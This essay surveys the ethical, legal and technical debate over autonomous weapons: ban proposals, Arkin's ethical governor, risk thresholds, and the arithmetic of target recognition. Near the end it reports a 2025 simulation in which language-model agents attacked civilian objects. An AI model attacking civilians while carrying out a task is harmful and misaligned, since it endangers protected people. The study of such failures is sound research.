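Suppose that soldiers attacking a town would kill twenty civilians by mistake and machines would kill ten. In Heyns's view, the army should still send the soldiers, even though ten more people would die to spare others from being killed by a machine. Human Rights Watch seldom addresses this choice because it doubts that machines would ever do better than soldiers. But the dignity argument affects the decision only if machines would kill fewer civilians. If they would kill more, the ordinary objection to killing civilians would be reason enough to prohibit them.

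Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who thought robots could be more restrained than soldiers, proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each attack against moral and legal rules. Human Rights Watch considers it very unlikely that anyone will build one that works. It adds that even a working one would not help, because software without consciousness or free will cannot be at fault for what it does.

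A common reply is that a bomb understands nothing either. Paulo Santos, a Brazilian contributor to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition*, wrote that the differences between an autonomous weapon and a cruise missile are "more technical than ethical or moral". He had signed a 2015 open letter from scientists that called for a ban, but as a pacifist who would oppose any weapon. He took little comfort in human control, since people had decided to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

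The American contributor to the same debate answered that a guided bomb is precise only in where it lands, and a person still chooses its target. The bomb does not need to understand death because the person aiming it can. An autonomous weapon chooses the target itself, and the wrong lies in killing someone when no person decided to.

This answers the point about cruise missiles but not the one about mines, since nobody chooses the particular person who steps on a mine. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons can accept the comparison and point out that most states have banned those mines too. But the states did so mainly because mines kill indiscriminately, so the mine ban is poor evidence that these states accept the dignity argument.

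Artillery is a harder case for the argument that autonomous weapons violate human dignity. A gunner who shells a trench knows no more about the individual soldiers in it than a commander who sends an autonomous weapon to attack whoever is there. If the gunner does not violate their dignity, it is difficult to see why the commander does. The objection becomes stronger as the weapon is given more freedom, because a commander who releases it over a whole district for a week has not decided to attack anyone in particular. On this reasoning, dignity supports strict limits on time and area more clearly than it supports a ban on every autonomous weapon.

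The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, also makes a version of the argument that applies whether a human or a machine decides to attack. Its *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021) objects that weapons that target people turn them into data for a machine to sense, sort and attack. Human approval would remove the wrong that Human Rights Watch describes, but not this one, so the campaign's *Our policies* proposes to ban autonomous weapons that target people "even when used with human control". But soldiers already fire at heat signatures on a screen, and the campaign would have to explain why that is acceptable. One possible answer is that a soldier can still recognise a person in the blur and hold fire.

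### The Martens clause and public opinion

Supporters of a ban also try to give these moral objections legal force through the Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it in 1899. The clause protects people in war where no treaty covers their case. Under the 1977 version, both civilians and combatants remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

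Critics of the ban regard the Martens Clause as a fallback for gaps in the law, which they think are rare. Human Rights Watch replies that autonomous weapons fall within such a gap because no treaty deals with them specifically. It offers two readings of the clause. Under the stronger reading, humanity and public conscience are legal standards in their own right, so a weapon that violates them is arguably unlawful already. Under the weaker reading, they only guide the interpretation of other rules that are in doubt.

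One problem with the stronger reading of the Martens Clause is that the ICRC holds that the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to every weapon, whatever its technology. If so, they cover autonomous weapons at least in part, and the gap in the law is smaller than Human Rights Watch suggests. Judges also have not used the clause to ban weapons outright. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called it an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but in the same opinion declined to declare nuclear weapons unlawful in all circumstances.

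The clause has had more influence on diplomats. Before the 1995 laser ban, experts at a series of ICRC meetings largely agreed that blinding people would offend humanity and public conscience. States then adopted the ban without agreeing that blinding lasers broke the core rules of war. The clause may likewise serve as a reason to write a treaty on autonomous weapons, rather than as a substitute for one.

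Human Rights Watch uses opinion surveys as evidence of public conscience. In a 2013 survey of Americans, 68 per cent of those with a view opposed the move towards fully autonomous weapons. Among serving members of the armed forces, 73 per cent were opposed. But serving members make up about half a per cent of American adults, so a national sample of a thousand would include only about five. In a 2015 international survey, 56 per cent opposed developing and using the weapons. The most common main reason, which 34 per cent of all respondents gave, was that humans should always make life-and-death decisions.

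The international survey covered 1,002 people in 54 countries, fewer than 19 per country on average, so it shows little about opinion in any one of them. Of its respondents, 67 per cent wanted an international ban, 11 points more than opposed the weapons, so some people wanted to ban weapons that they did not say they opposed. This suggests that the answers depended on the wording. Later polls found opposition of about 61 or 62 per cent, according to AlgeriaTech. Most people seem to dislike the idea, but these polls do not show whether they would still object to a weapon that spared civilians, or their own country's soldiers, which is the question at issue in the dignity argument.

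### What a ban would cover

In 2016 the campaign wanted to prohibit all weapons that attack without meaningful human control. Sauer suggested exempting defences such as Phalanx if they fire only at incoming munitions. The main supporters of a ban have since come to favour a "two-tier" treaty, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

The ICRC, which has called for new rules since 2021, would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose workings and effects users cannot understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as radars and warships, and only where no civilians are present. The treaty it proposes would also limit how long these weapons operate, over what area and how many attacks they make. A person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off. Where that is not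 feasible, the weapons would have to destroy or disable themselves.

On 13 November 2026, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, similarly proposed prohibiting weapons that target people "either by design or in practice", as well as those that users cannot fully understand, predict, explain and control (UN News, *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'*, 2026). The words "in practice" matter because an army could buy a drone for hunting vehicles and then use it against soldiers on foot.

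| Proposal | Ban based on control or predictability | Ban on targeting people | Other autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, 2016 | All weapons without meaningful human control over each attack | No separate ban | Outside the treaty |
| ICRC, 2026 | Weapons that users cannot understand, predict and explain | Yes | Limits on targets, place, time and number of attacks, with human supervision |
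| Türk, 2026 | Weapons that users cannot fully understand, predict, explain and control | Yes, by design or in practice | Binding rules |
| Stop Killer Robots | Weapons that do not allow meaningful human control | Yes, even under human control | Regulation |

The ban on unpredictable weapons looks the most modest, but its reach depends on how states would treat machine learning, in which software works out its own rules from examples. In one place the ICRC's example is a weapon whose behaviour can change after someone activates it, and a ban on only such weapons would prohibit few. Elsewhere it lists weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely to be unpredictable, which could include almost any new drone that recognises targets from camera images.

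A ban on targeting people is easier to define, and the ICRC notes that it has precedents. The 1997 mine treaty, for example, bans mines that a person sets off but not those designed for vehicles. The dignity argument does not fully support this distinction between people and vehicles, because a machine that destroys a tank kills its crew with no more understanding than one that shoots a soldier on foot. The practical argument supports it better, since a tank is easier to recognise than a combatant.

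So far, the campaigners have not persuaded the UN negotiators to include this ban. The text that the CCW's expert group completed in September 2026 affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep a paragraph that lists limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Stop Killer Robots complained in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), published the month before, that states had not addressed weapons that target people, but it still wanted them to begin negotiating from the text and add the ban during the negotiations.

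It is too late to ban many autonomous weapons in advance, because armies already use them against missiles, radars and warships. The ICRC has said the laser ban succeeded because nobody had fielded the weapons, and that is closer to being true of autonomous weapons that target people. In August 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres and ICRC president Spoljaric warned that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target humans autonomously. Activists whom ABC News cited in November said that armed drones able to strike targets independently had already reached conflict zones in a few instances, though not on a wide scale. The states that met that month gave themselves until 2028 to work out a possible agreement. If weapons that target people become common before then, supporters of a ban will have to persuade armies to give up something they already use, as supporters of the landmine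 treaty did.

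## The case for allowing combat robots under existing law

Opponents of a ban judge autonomous weapons as they would any other weapon, by what they do to people when an army uses them. Their case begins with the argument that if a machine would kill fewer civilians than the soldiers it replaced, more civilians would die under a ban. Human Rights Watch left those deaths out when it assessed the harms of a ban.

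### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, was convinced that a robot could behave better in battle than soldiers do, and he thought this reason enough to try to build one, although he did not expect it to behave perfectly. Lin and colleagues also used soldiers' behavior as the standard in their Navy study. They thought it looked like "a low standard to satisfy", given how often soldiers break the law of war.

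Arkin's first reason is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who can't tell whether an approaching driver is lost or carrying a bomb may shoot, because waiting could be fatal. An army can make a robot wait and accept the risk of losing it. A robot also doesn't get angry when its unit loses a member. Arkin lists revenge for heavy losses among the usual explanations of war crimes, along with poor training, unclear orders and contempt for the enemy.

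Stress also distorts the judgement of people who mean to obey the law. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Arkin blamed the mistake partly on "scenario fulfillment", in which people under pressure accept information that fits what they already believe and disregard the rest. He thought engineers could build robots without this weakness. He also expected robots to have better senses than soldiers, including radar that works through walls, and to combine reports from many sources faster than a person could.

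Arkin lists the reasons why people kill civilians in war and argues that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. This argument is stronger for crimes that soldiers commit against orders than for crimes they commit under orders. It is plausible for revenge and looting, but the list also includes ethnic cleansing, punishing a population to make it comply, and killing civilians to help win the war. Leaders often choose these as policies, and a robot could carry out such a policy without sharing the thinking behind it.

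Arkin also cites a Second World War study in which only 15 per cent of 400 American soldiers fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 per cent had the chance. Historians have since disputed the figure. If it is even roughly right, many soldiers are reluctant to kill. That reluctance presumably protects some civilians too, and a robot would not have it unless someone programmed it in.

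### What the 2006 survey measured

Arkin and the Navy study both relied on a survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office, which questioned troops in Iraq in August and September 2006. The Sun Journal reported that the sample was 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent of the whole sample agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. About 10 per cent reported mistreating a non-combatant, which Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, defines as stealing from non-combatants, damaging property unnecessarily, or hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily.

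The answers fit Arkin's account of why soldiers misbehave. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels, and troops who had lost a team member reported more violations. The Los Angeles Times reported that misconduct also became more frequent as stress rose.

But the rates are uncertain. According to HuffPost, officials chose the units that had seen the most combat, so the survey probably overstates misconduct across the whole force. This matters less for Arkin's purpose, since those are the troops a combat robot would replace. Underreporting may have the opposite effect, because some troops may not admit to acts that breach moral norms, as *Combat exposure and behavioral health in U.S. Army Special Forces* (2022) warns about its own survey. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as "necessary". The published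 totals seem inconsistent too. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, report from the same survey that 13 per cent of soldiers had damaged property unnecessarily, more than the 10 per cent said to have committed any of the listed acts.

A bigger problem for the comparison with robots is that the published questions about the troops' own conduct did not cover killing. About half of the soldiers and 40 per cent of the Marines said they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant. But the survey did not ask how often they had shot the wrong person themselves, which is the error rate an autonomous weapon would have to beat. The fact that a drone will never loot a house does not show that it would choose its targets better than a soldier.

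The human standard can also improve. In the winter of 2007 to 2008, an American division in Iraq gave its soldiers a 60- to 90-minute session on battlefield ethics. Officers and sergeants taught their own subordinates, using clips from war films such as *Platoon* to start discussions. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers from one brigade before the training with 421 afterwards. The share who reported damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36 to 59 per cent. Reports of hitting or kicking also fell, from 6.1 to 3.3 per cent, but that change could have been due to chance.

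The Iraq study had no untrained group for comparison, and soldiers who had just heard their commanders condemn misconduct may have become less willing to admit it. *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* describes the effect of such training on ethical decisions as under-researched and treats the Iraq study as a notable exception. Still, if an hour or so of discussion can cut some kinds of misconduct by more than half, a robot that outperforms the soldiers of 2006 may not outperform well-trained ones.

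### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, funded by the US Army, tried to show how a robot could obey the law of war. Its "ethical governor", named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed, is software that sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the hardware that fires. It blocks lethal force unless someone has authorised it and accepted responsibility for it, and the attack then passes each of the governor's checks.

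The governor first gathers evidence. The robot's sensors assign each possible target to a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, with a certainty score that must exceed a threshold people set before the mission. The software then turns the robot's information into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".

Next it compares these statements with a list of prohibitions. Prohibitions from the law of war stay in permanent memory, and changing them requires special permission under a two-key system. The list also includes prohibitions from the orders for a particular mission, which go into temporary memory. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack. If none applies, it allows the attack only if the orders require one on this kind of target.

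The last check is proportionality. The governor starts with the most effective weapon on board, estimates the deaths and damage from every point where the robot could release it, and selects the least harmful point. If even that would do too much harm for a target of this importance, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon passes, it blocks the attack. The limits are set in a table that allows no collateral damage for targets in the lowest of five ranks of importance and a great deal for those in the highest.

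Each prohibition also includes an explanation in ordinary language. When the governor blocks an attack, it reports which rule it applied, a more exact account than most soldiers could give for holding their fire. The planning software or a human commander can then use that report to look for another course of action.

The team tested a prototype in a computer simulation, with an imaginary drone carrying missiles and 500-pound bombs. They described two scenarios in detail.

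| Check | Enemy soldiers at a funeral | Enemy convoy near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Is the target identified with enough certainty? | Yes | Yes |
| Does a prohibition apply? | Yes, the cemetery is a protected cultural site | Only to release points that would damage the hospital |
| Do the orders require an attack? | Not reached | Yes |
| Is the expected harm low enough? | Not reached | Yes, from a point that spares both buildings |
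| Result | No attack | The drone may bomb the convoy, possibly killing the people in the taxi |

The convoy scenario shows how much the designers had decided in advance. For the test, they invented a 90 per cent chance that the bomb would destroy a small convoy and a 20 per cent chance that the missile would. They also assumed that the bomb could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away and the missile only up to 20 feet. The governor began with the most effective weapon and stopped at the first acceptable result, so it did not check whether a missile would have spared the taxi. A military lawyer might object, because the duty of precaution extends to the choice of weapon. A programmer could easily change the order of the search, but people would still have to decide how many civilian deaths to accept for a better chance of destroying the convoy.

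The governor depends above all on the robot recognising its target correctly. The simulated drone did so in both scenarios. If it had confidently mistaken a line of buses full of refugees for the convoy, the governor would have applied the same rules to the wrong facts. Arkin's team called accurate recognition "a major assumption", and Arkin listed it among the remaining "daunting problems", along with turning the law of war into logic that a machine can use.

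The simulation showed that software can apply a set of rules to facts it has been given. No human soldiers were tested on the same two scenarios, so the simulation provides no evidence for Arkin's central claim that robots would behave better than soldiers. Arkin himself wrote that it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed. He later told Robohub that his team had developed a version of the governor for health care.

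### The Navy study's test of acceptable risk

Even a robot with a governor would sometimes kill the wrong people, so someone has to decide how much of that risk is acceptable. Lin and colleagues proposed five considerations: whether the people at risk consent, whether their consent is informed, who they are, how serious and how probable the harm is, and who decides.

Lin and colleagues soon dropped both kinds of consent. The commander who deploys a robot accepts the risk on behalf of the military and, in their view, answers for the result. Nearby civilians have not accepted the risk, but the law of war does not require an army to ask for their consent or tell them exactly how much danger they are in. Lin and colleagues added that explaining the danger to an enemy population could look like terrorism. Soldiers also have no general right to safety from their own side's weapons. The same is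 true of artillery. Without a consent requirement, however, the civilians who might die have no say, and their protection depends on the other considerations.

Who is at risk matters more, because soldiers are expected to face dangers that civilians are not. Lin and colleagues concluded that deploying a robot would raise serious moral doubts until it posed no more risk to civilians than a human soldier does. As for the seriousness of the harm, they saw no objection in principle to a machine that kills enemy soldiers, because soldiers already risk death, but they would have condemned one that tortured enemy soldiers.

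"Combat Robots and the Foreseeable Threats of Autonomous Weapons" considers three ways to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Leaving the decision to each soldier's judgement fails because civilians bear much of the risk. Asking what a reasonable person would accept is difficult because battlefield conditions are hard to foresee. The paper adopts an objective standard, under which evidence and expert testimony determine whether a risk is acceptable.

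The first-generation problem is most serious for this objective standard, because much of the evidence would have to come from the weapon's first victims. A remote off switch does not solve the problem, because the operator will normally use it only after something has gone wrong.

As a remedy, Lin and colleagues proposed testing robots in stages. A robot would start in simulations and places without people, then pass increasingly difficult and realistic trials, encountering civilians only at the end. An army could deploy it once the tests showed that its mistakes were, on average, no worse than a typical soldier's. They admitted that testing "could never guarantee that autonomous robots would not make horrible mistakes", but argued that nobody can guarantee this of soldiers either, and that robots should not have to be perfect when people are not.

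This is a fair answer, but the threshold is hard to apply. An army would first need to know how often a typical soldier shoots the wrong person, which the 2006 survey did not measure. It would then need to run a very large number of trials. Suppose that soldiers wrongly shoot a civilian once in every thousand encounters. A robot would have to get through about 3,000 realistic encounters without such an error before its testers could be 95 per cent confident that its rate was no higher. The testers might have to start again after a major change to its software.

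Comparing soldiers and robots "on average" also leaves out a difference in how their errors occur. Soldiers mostly make mistakes separately, while robots that run the same program share its faults. A thousand robots could match the soldiers' average over a year and still make most of their errors in one afternoon, when the enemy starts using a vehicle that the software confuses with an ambulance.

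### Later work on risk thresholds

More recently, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues proposed a more formal method in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, borrowing from how climate scientists assess risk. Assessors consider how dangerous a weapon is, who and what is within its reach, how vulnerable they are, and what safeguards exist. They then place each possible harm on a grid with five levels of severity and five of likelihood, which rates the risk as negligible, low, high or extreme.

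Unlike the Navy study, the method accounts for how much the assessors know. If they think a targeting error is unlikely but have weak evidence, they treat it as more likely. On the sample grid, this would raise the rating of a major harm in the lowest likelihood band from "low" to "high". A new weapon would therefore start with a worse rating and improve it through testing. The first-generation problem would then at least count against the weapon, but it would remain, since some of the strongest evidence would still come from combat.

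The grid is only an illustration, and it is coarse. Its lowest likelihood band runs from zero to 20 per cent, so a weapon with a 15 per cent chance of causing major harm could get a "low" rating. For a weapon that an army uses thousands of times, assessors would need to distinguish one chance in a hundred from one in a million, and say whether the probability is per attack or per war.

The two approaches differ most on who decides. Lin and colleagues trusted evidence and experts, and took the typical soldier as a fixed benchmark. Blanchard and colleagues argue that evidence cannot show how much risk a community is willing to take, and would leave that to a forum that included armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations. They suggest that the forum could weigh a legal principle against the military interest in using a weapon with a formula from legal theory:

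priority of the principle = (harm to the principle × its general weight) ÷ (importance of the military interest × its general weight)

Suppose the two general weights are equal. If harm to the principle scores 4 and the military interest scores 2, the result is 2. A higher result means a stronger case for restricting the weapon. Blanchard and colleagues decline to assign real numbers because states have not agreed on any and critics could call them arbitrary.

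The formula suits proportionality, which already involves this kind of weighing. It suits distinction badly, although Blanchard and colleagues use distinction as their example. The law forbids a commander to attack civilians on purpose, however large the military advantage. A forum could reasonably discuss how many honest mistakes to tolerate, but it could not trade away the duty to aim only at lawful targets.

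### Müller's argument and the claim that existing law suffices

In *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (2016), the philosopher Vincent Müller went further than Arkin and argued that autonomous weapons would probably make the world better. His argument starts from the law of war, which already forbids using a weapon that cannot tell combatants from civilians where that distinction matters. Engineers can test whether a particular machine can make the distinction, and Müller sees no reason in principle why none ever could. On this view, Sharkey's doubts about recognition are a reason not to use machines that fail such tests, but they do not justify banning the rest.

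Müller gives the example of an aircraft that a commander sends to a stretch of ocean where only the enemy's navy is likely to be. The commander judges distinction and proportionality in advance by choosing the place, much as a ship's captain does before switching on the Phalanx gun. The example works because warships are easy to recognise and few civilians live at sea. Müller concedes that building a machine that can distinguish fighters from civilians will be very difficult "for some time", so this part of the argument does not yet apply to cities.

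Müller then argues that a technology should not be ruled out just because it can cause deaths for which nobody is to blame. If an exceptional flood destroys a bridge that engineers built with proper care, people may die without anyone being responsible, yet societies go on building bridges. Müller adds that robots would record what they did, which could make it easier to convict people of war crimes.

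As for the consequences, Müller expects fewer deaths among soldiers and civilians, because robots do not rape, panic or take revenge and can let the enemy shoot first. He weighs this against their poor common sense and the risk that governments will go to war more readily. He thinks this risk is mostly temporary and not much greater than with remotely controlled weapons.

Müller offers no figures for any of this, and the conclusion depends on them. If autonomous weapons cut the deaths in each war by 20%, a 25% rise in the number of similar wars would cancel the gain. He concludes that the weapons are good news if they do not make war substantially more likely. He also writes that the consequences "would certainly be bad" if the weapons became cheap and easy to obtain, which is a large exception now that armies buy small attack drones by the thousand.

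Russia and the United States have maintained at the CCW that existing humanitarian law, properly applied, already governs autonomous weapons, and Israel has taken a similar view. Russia's representative made a similar argument at the Moscow round table in 2016. The United States has also argued that autonomy can reduce civilian casualties, for example in munitions that disable themselves if they miss their target.

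One advantage of relying on existing law is that its general rules cover weapons nobody has invented yet. A treaty banning autonomous weapons would have to define them, and Müller points out that autonomy comes in degrees, which makes it hard to say exactly what a ban would cover. Governments can also add their own safeguards. The American directive of 2012 required that autonomous weapons allow commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that novel ones pass a policy review before formal development began. Müller notes, however, that a government can withdraw such a policy whenever it likes.

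Existing law forbids indiscriminate weapons but does not specify how many errors make a weapon indiscriminate. This is the law's weakest point, and the one the Navy study found hardest. Article 36 leaves each state to decide the answer and does not require it to publish its decision. Two governments could test the same drone, reach opposite conclusions and both believe they had obeyed the law.

Müller thinks existing law is insufficient. He wants binding international standards for how reliably a weapon must distinguish targets and judge proportionality, and would make it a war crime to manufacture or distribute a weapon that fell short of them. His proposal is closer to the limits the ICRC proposes for weapons it would not ban than to the Russian position. A person can accept Arkin's and Müller's arguments against a ban and still conclude that states need a new treaty.

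### A soldier aided by machines

Critics reply that Arkin is wrong to compare a robot that decides alone with a frightened soldier who has only a rifle, because armies can give the soldier the machine's sensors and warnings and still let the soldier decide. Even Heyns, the UN investigator who doubted that machines should ever have power over life and death, wrote that they might comply with the law in some circumstances, "especially if used alongside human soldiers", as Müller quotes him.

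Most of Arkin's reasons apply to this combination too. Better sensors and software that combines many reports also help a human operator, and an operator far from the battlefield has no need to shoot first out of fear. The ethical governor would also work with a human-operated weapon, because it only blocks or adjusts attacks that a person or another system has proposed. An army that wanted fewer unlawful killings could install one without giving up human decisions.

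The aided soldier would still get angry and tired, and might override a correct warning or approve a mistaken one. Whether people in that position add useful judgement or merely approve what the software suggests is an empirical question. Lin and colleagues expected that keeping a human in the loop would seriously reduce efficiency before long, and thought a robot might soon judge risks better than an operator thousands of miles away.

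In some cases, such as missile defence and jammed drones, the aided soldier is not available. When a drone loses its link, the army must choose between letting it continue alone, calling off the attack, and using something cruder, such as artillery. If the army would otherwise shell the area, an autonomous drone might well be safer for civilians, provided the drone can tell a lawful target from an unlawful one.

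## Whether machines can attack only lawful targets

To choose targets lawfully, a weapon would have to recognise what its sensors detect, such as a person holding a rifle. It would also have to judge that person's legal status, since he may be a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding his goats, and the law protects even a fighter once he is wounded or surrenders. Finally, it would have to weigh proportionality, for instance whether killing a fighter justifies the expected harm to the family in the house behind him.

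Software has become much better at recognition since the early assessments, and most laboratory and battlefield evidence concerns that ability. But the main legal objections concern status and proportionality, so a high score in a recognition test does little to answer them.

### Legal status and proportionality

Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, argued that robots could not obey the rule of distinction because they lacked adequate senses, a usable definition of a civilian, and common sense. Cameras, lasers and heat sensors might show that something was human, but not much else. Laboratory software could recognise faces, but not on people who were moving. He noted that British teenagers beat surveillance cameras by wearing hoods.

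Sharkey considered the lack of a definition of a civilian just as serious. A programmer can write "if civilian, do not shoot", but the computer then needs a test for who is a civilian. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense. The 1977 Protocol defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and adds that anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. These rules help people who already have a fair idea of what a combatant is, but a computer lacks that knowledge. Sharkey gave the example of children forced to carry empty rifles, whom a robot could be wrong to shoot even if it recognised every rifle correctly.

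Changes in software have weakened Sharkey's argument about definitions more than his other arguments. He assumed that someone must write down a procedure for the computer to follow, but modern software learns categories from labelled examples, without a written definition. Labelling people by legal status, however, requires knowing which people in the training pictures really were civilians, and armies often do not know this even after an attack.

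Whether a person is a lawful target can also depend on facts that a picture does not show. Soldiers may lawfully shoot a farmer while he is planting a roadside bomb, but not when he is digging his field a week later, and the two scenes may look alike from the air. A soldier on the ground has the same difficulty but can shout a warning, wait, or ask a neighbour, while a remote operator has fewer of these options. In 2002, the CIA crew of a Predator mistook a man in Afghanistan for Osama bin Laden and killed three people, who were later reported to be local men collecting scrap metal.

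Sharkey conceded in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009) that if all the combatants wore clearly marked uniforms, the problems "might not be much different" from those of ordinary bombardment. He thought this mattered little, because armies wanted robots mainly for fighting insurgents. The concession matters more now that two uniformed armies are fighting each other with drones in Ukraine, although uniforms do not show who is wounded or trying to surrender.

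Sharkey divided proportionality into an easy problem, how to reduce the harm of an attack already decided on, and a hard one, whether to attack at all. For the easy problem, the US military had software known as "bugsplat", which helped planners choose a bomb. In Sharkey's example, such software might mean that a strike near a school with 200 children killed only 50 of them. Arkin's ethical governor also solved the easy problem when it searched for the least harmful place to release a bomb, but people had already answered the hard question when they filled in its table of acceptable damage.

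Sharkey's earlier objection that there is nothing to measure applies to the hard problem, since nobody has a scale for comparing an insurgent's death with a child's. The military advantage is uncertain too. An informant may have lied about who is in the house, and a successful strike may turn the local population against the army. But commanders make these decisions almost daily without such a scale, so its absence does not prove that only a human can decide. It still makes a machine's decisions very hard to test, because there is no agreed list of right answers to compare them with.

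Language models can now discuss a proposed attack without any formula, which Sharkey did not foresee, but the early results are poor. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes 90 simulated crises in which three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, acted as agents in a conflict. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. The researchers used the models off the shelf, and newer ones may do better. But the rule the models broke, distinction, is simpler than proportionality.

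### Canning's proposal to target only weapons

In *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, John Canning, a chief engineer at the US Navy's weapons laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, proposed to "let the machines target other machines" and let men target men, so that machines would not have to judge whether a person was a lawful target. A robot could find and destroy enemy weapons by itself, but a human operator would take control whenever the target was a person. The robot would first use non-lethal means to persuade the enemy to abandon the weapon, though anyone who kept using it might die.

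Canning's reasons were partly financial. The armed forces assigned an operator to every armed robot to avoid accidental killings, which he called a "performance- and cost-killer" for large numbers of robots. There were also precedents for weapons that, in his image, attack the bow or the arrow but not the archer. The Phalanx gun and the Patriot air-defence system could already fire automatically at missiles, and the CAPTOR sea mine released a torpedo at submarines while ignoring surface ships.

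The proposal works well for a missile in flight, which has nobody aboard, but badly for a rifle in someone's hands. Canning quoted an air force lawyer, Major R. Craig Burton, who said that in many situations it makes no legal difference whether an attacker targets the gun or the person holding it. The Register's *New Laws of Robotics proposed for US kill-bots* (2007) pointed out that a robot could therefore decide on its own to destroy a rifle and count the death of the person holding it as collateral damage.

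In *Killing Made Easy*, Sharkey (2012) objected that a robot usually could not pinpoint a weapon without also pinpointing the person using it. He imagined a robot killing a little girl because she pointed her ice cream at it. An enemy could also trick the robot by putting weapons on the roof of a school or hospital.

Better cameras might save the girl with the ice cream, because the robot misidentified an object. But even perfect recognition of rifles would not establish whether a person holding one is a fighter, and Burton's remark applies only if that person is already a lawful target. Recognising a tank, by contrast, largely settles the status of the people inside. Canning's rule would therefore be much safer if it covered only weapons that civilians do not own, such as tanks, warships and missile launchers.

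Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty rule on reviewing new weapons, has reached a similar boundary for different reasons. Its paper *Targeting people* (2019) warns that machines may attack civilians, or fighters who are out of the fight. It also asks whether measures to manage this risk could weaken people's protection in the long run. For instance, if armies gave civilians radio tags, soldiers might come to treat anyone without a tag as a target. Article 36 wants a treaty to prohibit systems that target people, whereas Canning wanted to get more armed robots into service.

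### Why a small error rate can still mean mostly civilian victims

Even good recognition software can be dangerous where combatants are rare. Suppose a drone observes 1,000 people in a town, of whom 20 are combatants. Its software correctly flags 95 per cent of combatants and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilians. It would flag 19 combatants and 49 civilians, so 72 per cent of the people it flagged would be civilians.

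The share depends on the mixture of people as well as on the software:

civilian share of those flagged = (civilians × false-alarm rate) ÷ (civilians × false-alarm rate + combatants × detection rate)

The same software gives very different results in other places.

| Place | Combatants among 1,000 people | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilian share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
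| Town | 20 | 19 | 49 | 72% |
| Village where half the people are fighters | 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| Front-line trenches | 980 | 931 | 1 | 0.1% |

For civilians to make up 5 per cent of the people flagged in the town, the software could flag only one civilian along with the 19 combatants. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall fiftyfold, from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If the drone checked everyone it had flagged with a different sensor of the same accuracy, about 18 combatants and two or three civilians would remain flagged, and the civilian share would drop to 12 per cent. But if the first camera mistook a man's spade for a rifle, another camera looking from the same angle may make the same mistake.

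The same arithmetic applies to a soldier with the same error rates. It shows why a flag from the software is not enough to justify an attack. In the town, a flagged person is still more likely to be a civilian than a combatant, and the 1977 Protocol requires attackers to treat doubtful cases as civilians. The arithmetic also supports limits on where an autonomous weapon may operate, because an army can often reduce civilian deaths more by confining the weapon to the trenches than by improving its software.

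### Tests of vision models on military targets

Current models can do very well at recognition alone. In *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about synthetic aperture radar images of military vehicles. This type of radar builds images from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. Vehicles are hard to identify in these images, and a human analyst may need months of training and years of practice. The model identified fine details of the targets with 98 per cent accuracy.

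Models without special training did much worse in early 2025. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared 13 of them on a dataset called ADAS. That abbreviation usually refers to driver-assistance systems, so the pictures probably show roads rather than battlefields. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 65 per cent, and the oldest, CLIP, scored at most about 11 per cent. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are weak evidence of what an army could use today.

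The 98 per cent result also needs careful interpretation, because a model can be excellent at telling one military vehicle from another and still mistake some civilian lorries for military ones. Suppose a model mistook 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones, and a drone used it to search a city with 10 tanks and 10,000 civilian vehicles. The drone would flag about 200 civilian vehicles along with the tanks. An army would need to know the model's false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic before relying on it there.

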